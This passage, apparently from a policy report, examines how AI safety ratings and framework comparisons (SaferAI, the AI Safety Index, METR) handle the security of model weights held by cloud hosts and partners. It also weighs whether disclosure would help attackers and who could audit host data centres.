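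The criteria on security measures, as described in the results, cover precision, proof and outside verification, but not who holds the weights. The researchers' explanation of Anthropic's 40% doesn't mention its partner clause. Even a dedicated criterion on partners would barely affect the overall score, because one criterion out of 65 is worth about 1.5 percentage points on average. The scores are for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

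### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) assesses nine companies on far more than their safety frameworks. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, including whistleblowing rules and military work. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six domains, including safety frameworks. Each expert graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much a company's protection of model weights affected its grade.

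The table compares the index with the SaferAI study for the main developers and hosts. The study's "risk treatment" part covers security as well as safeguards against misuse and loss of control.

| Company | SaferAI study, overall | SaferAI study, risk treatment | AI Safety Index, safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | C |
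| Meta | 21% | 20% | C− |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | D |

Amazon averaged 23% for risk treatment, even though that average includes the study's highest score for security measures. The index leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, two of the companies that hold other developers' most valuable weights.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their weights, because they rarely disclose it. It looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This doesn't measure weight security, because a company could test a model's hacking ability thoroughly and still protect its weights poorly.

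The institute also sent the nine companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record, and five replied. The survey's four groups of questions cover whistleblowing, outside testing before release, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams. None is devoted to the security of weights, at partners or elsewhere.

The graders' evidence sheets list the EU Code's security duties, Commitment 6 and the Security Goal, next to each company's measures. But the institute supplied the duties as background and didn't require graders to grade frameworks against them. A grader could therefore give a framework a good mark without asking whether it meets the Code's standard at a rented data centre.

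According to the institute, SaferAI updated its own ratings of company frameworks in July 2026. The percentages above come from the earlier study, so they are best read as grades for particular texts rather than for the companies today.

### Comparisons without grades

METR's comparison of the same twelve frameworks looks for nine common elements, including weight security, and quotes the relevant passages but gives no scores. It is useful for finding the frameworks' wording, but not for judging it. For example, METR counts weight security as present in xAI's framework, even though xAI's description of its measures earned 0% in the SaferAI study. Both are right, because METR checks only whether a framework covers the topic.

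METR does not list partners among its nine elements. It does reproduce Anthropic's old partner clause, the only one of its excerpts on weight security that deals with a partner's environment, but it doesn't point out that the other companies had nothing similar.

METR also observes that safeguards against misuse work only while the weights are "securely within the possession of the developer". METR presumably means control rather than physical possession, which would exclude every copy at a cloud host. But a developer can't assume it has control when another company owns the machines and employs the people who maintain them.

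An earlier study by Stelling, Yang and others compared company practice with the third draft of the EU Code. Its security comparison is out of date because the final Code dropped the draft's SL3 requirement. A company whose practice matched the draft wouldn't necessarily meet its own Security Goal, and readers can't tell from the comparison whether the company's hosts meet that goal.

### Credit for a promise that may not have been kept

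The Future of Life Institute's previous index, which Cumming (2025) announced on 2 December 2025 in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, covered partners in more detail. In its evidence sheets, dated November, the institute noted that Anthropic had to document compliance when it deployed models in third-party environments. It listed this duty under both of Anthropic's ASL-3 standards, the one against theft and the one against misuse. It listed nothing similar for any other company.

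The sheets were accurate about the text. That same month, Habryka argued that Anthropic's cloud hosts could take the weights and that Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its policy. Both could be right, because the institute reviewed what Anthropic had promised and Habryka asked whether the company had kept its promise.

The sheet's wording combines two questions that a proper compliance review would have had to separate. The first is whether Anthropic fulfilled its duty to document how its models would meet the security criteria at a partner. It could have written that document, and its 2025 report on ASL-3 suggests that it did at least some of the work. The second is whether the partner's machines then resisted the attackers on Anthropic's list, which nobody can determine by reading the policy.

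A review of the frameworks' texts could rank a developer above another whose weights are much harder to steal. Suppose one developer promises equivalent protection but keeps its weights with Birch, the invented host whose administrators can copy them unnoticed. Another promises nothing about partners but uses Alder, which meets the full standard. The review would favour the first developer on this point.

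Stelling and colleagues recognise this weakness, warning that their method may overrate a company with detailed commitments and poor follow-through, and underrate one with good practices and little documentation. They give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card after committing to share its test results. They argue that outsiders can't tell which kind of company they are assessing without independent audits.

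The 2026 index's evidence sheet covers version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, and its entry on protective measures no longer mentions partners' environments. The institute strongly criticises Anthropic and other companies for weakening their promises to pause development, but it doesn't mention the loss of the partner clause in its key findings or its recommendations to Anthropic. Anthropic's overall grade was C+ in both editions, though too much else changed between them to tell from the grade what the graders thought of the clause, if they considered it at all.

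### What reviewers cannot see

The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues checked only whether a framework describes a process. To judge how good the process is, they would need internal documents and data on whether the protections work.

For weights at a cloud host, one missing document is the contract, which would show what the developer can demand of the host and whether it can inspect the site. Audit reports are also missing, and would show whether anyone has tested the host's protections and against which attackers. A Signatory's full Model Report should explain how its security measures meet its Security Goal, but only the EU AI Office is entitled to an unredacted copy.

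A reviewer who sees only the contract, the audit report or the Model Report could still reach the wrong conclusion. A strict contract doesn't show that the host complies with it. A clean audit report may cover the host's general cloud service but not the accounts that hold the model, and the developer writes its own Model Report.

### Would publishing more help attackers?

Developers answer requests for more detail by pointing out that attackers read their publications too. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 sheets, Meta makes a similar argument about dangerous capabilities, withholding details of how someone could carry out its threat scenarios because it wants to balance transparency against security. Anthropic shares its list of concerning weapons-related capabilities only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute. It also allows itself to redact its Risk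 Reports to protect information about the organisations it works with, and Clinton declined to discuss specific partnerships when he replied to Habryka.

The argument is sound for some facts. A diagram of the network around Claude's servers would help a thief plan an attack. The names of the engineers who can approve access would also help, since the thief could try to bribe them or steal their passwords. A report of an unrepaired flaw would be even more useful. Secrecy can make a system with other defences harder to attack, though it is weak as the only defence.

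It is much less convincing for the facts that would answer the five questions:

| Fact | Value to an attacker | Could the developer publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether contracts hold every host to the developer's own standard | Very low | Yes |
| Whether that standard covers attacks by the host's staff | Low, because the staff already know what they can reach | Yes |
| Who audited each host, when, and against which attackers | Low | Yes |
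| Whether a host that fails must improve or lose the weights | Very low | Yes |
| How many people at the hosts can reach the weights | Some | Yes, as a rounded total |
| Which host failed an audit, and why | High until the host fixes the problem | Afterwards |
| Network layouts, alert settings, and names of staff with access | High | No |

The rounded total would have been particularly useful to Habryka and Karnofsky, who had to guess the number. An attacker would learn little from a total given as "fewer than 100" or "more than 1,000".

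A developer could object that publishing good audit results for two hosts and nothing for a third would show attackers where to try first. It could avoid this by making one statement about all its hosts, or by publishing results after a fixed delay. If it couldn't truthfully make such a statement because one host was weak, that would justify waiting to publish until the host was fixed, but not withholding the results permanently.

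The companies' behaviour also weakens the case for secrecy. Amazon names its encryption standards in its safety framework, and AWS has published an outside review of its Nitro hardware. Cloud companies evidently think they can disclose a good deal about their security without becoming easy to attack, at least when disclosure reassures customers.

Developers may have other reasons not to disclose more. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can create legal liability, and they note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. But they argue that this risk is part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. A developer may also have promised its host to keep their contract confidential, but the two companies could agree to publish a sentence about its security terms.

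An outside check can replace publication for facts that should stay secret. For example, an auditor can read a company's network diagram and publish only the conclusion. In some of their criteria, Stelling and colleagues give credit for outside verification even where a company makes no firm public commitment.

### Who could check a partner's site

Three new arrangements could give outsiders a closer look at developers: audits under an Illinois law, SB 315, from 2028; the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to admit; and the outside auditors in the White House accord. In each case, access to the developer is distinct from access to the companies that host its models. Anthropic can open its own offices and files to anyone it likes, but it can't admit an auditor to an Amazon data centre without Amazon's agreement.

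SB 315 has the advantage of being law. According to the Future of Life Institute, it requires a large frontier developer to have a framework for its own models, as the California and New York laws do. That doesn't make Amazon answerable for Claude, so an auditor would need a separate audit power or a right under Anthropic's contract to enter Amazon's buildings.

What an auditor checks matters as much as where they can go. An auditor hired to check a developer against its own framework can find only breaches of that framework. They might discover that the developer keeps its weights with Birch, confirm that the framework sets no standard for partners, and report full compliance. A stricter framework would make the same audit much more useful.

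Embedded evaluators could be valuable even if they never left the developer's premises. With access to the right files, they could read the hosting contracts, see any audit reports the hosts had supplied, and find out how the developer decided who counts as an insider. That would answer several questions that Habryka and Clinton could not make progress on in public. But the evaluators could not tell from those files whether the hosts' accounts of their own staff and machines were true.

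This depends on what the developers allow their evaluators to examine. Someone brought in to test whether a model is dangerous may not need to see a contract with Microsoft, and may not know how to judge a data centre's security. So a pledge to admit evaluators isn't by itself a pledge to let them check hosts. To do that, evaluators would need a remit that covers weight security, permission to report their findings, and either access to the hosts or evidence that didn't come only from the hosts.

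The auditors under the White House accord would face the same obstacle. A developer that agrees to an outside audit binds only itself, and its hosts are separate companies with their own secrets and other customers to protect. Even a host that accepted an audit of its own AI models wouldn't have agreed to an inspection of the machines that run another company's models.

The most direct solution is a contract term that gives the customer, its auditor and the regulator a right to inspect, as the EU requires for banks' critical suppliers. Hosts could reasonably resist a separate inspection for every developer, but one auditor could examine Amazon's Bedrock accounts for both Anthropic and OpenAI. The two developers would have to agree on which attackers the auditor should test for, and whether those include Amazon's own staff and managers.

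The auditor would also have to be independent of the host. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers whether their outside evaluators had financial or governance ties to them, or a material commercial dependence on them. The same questions would be useful about an auditor's ties to the host, because an audit firm that earns much of its income from Amazon has a reason to be lenient with Amazon, even if Anthropic pays for the audit.
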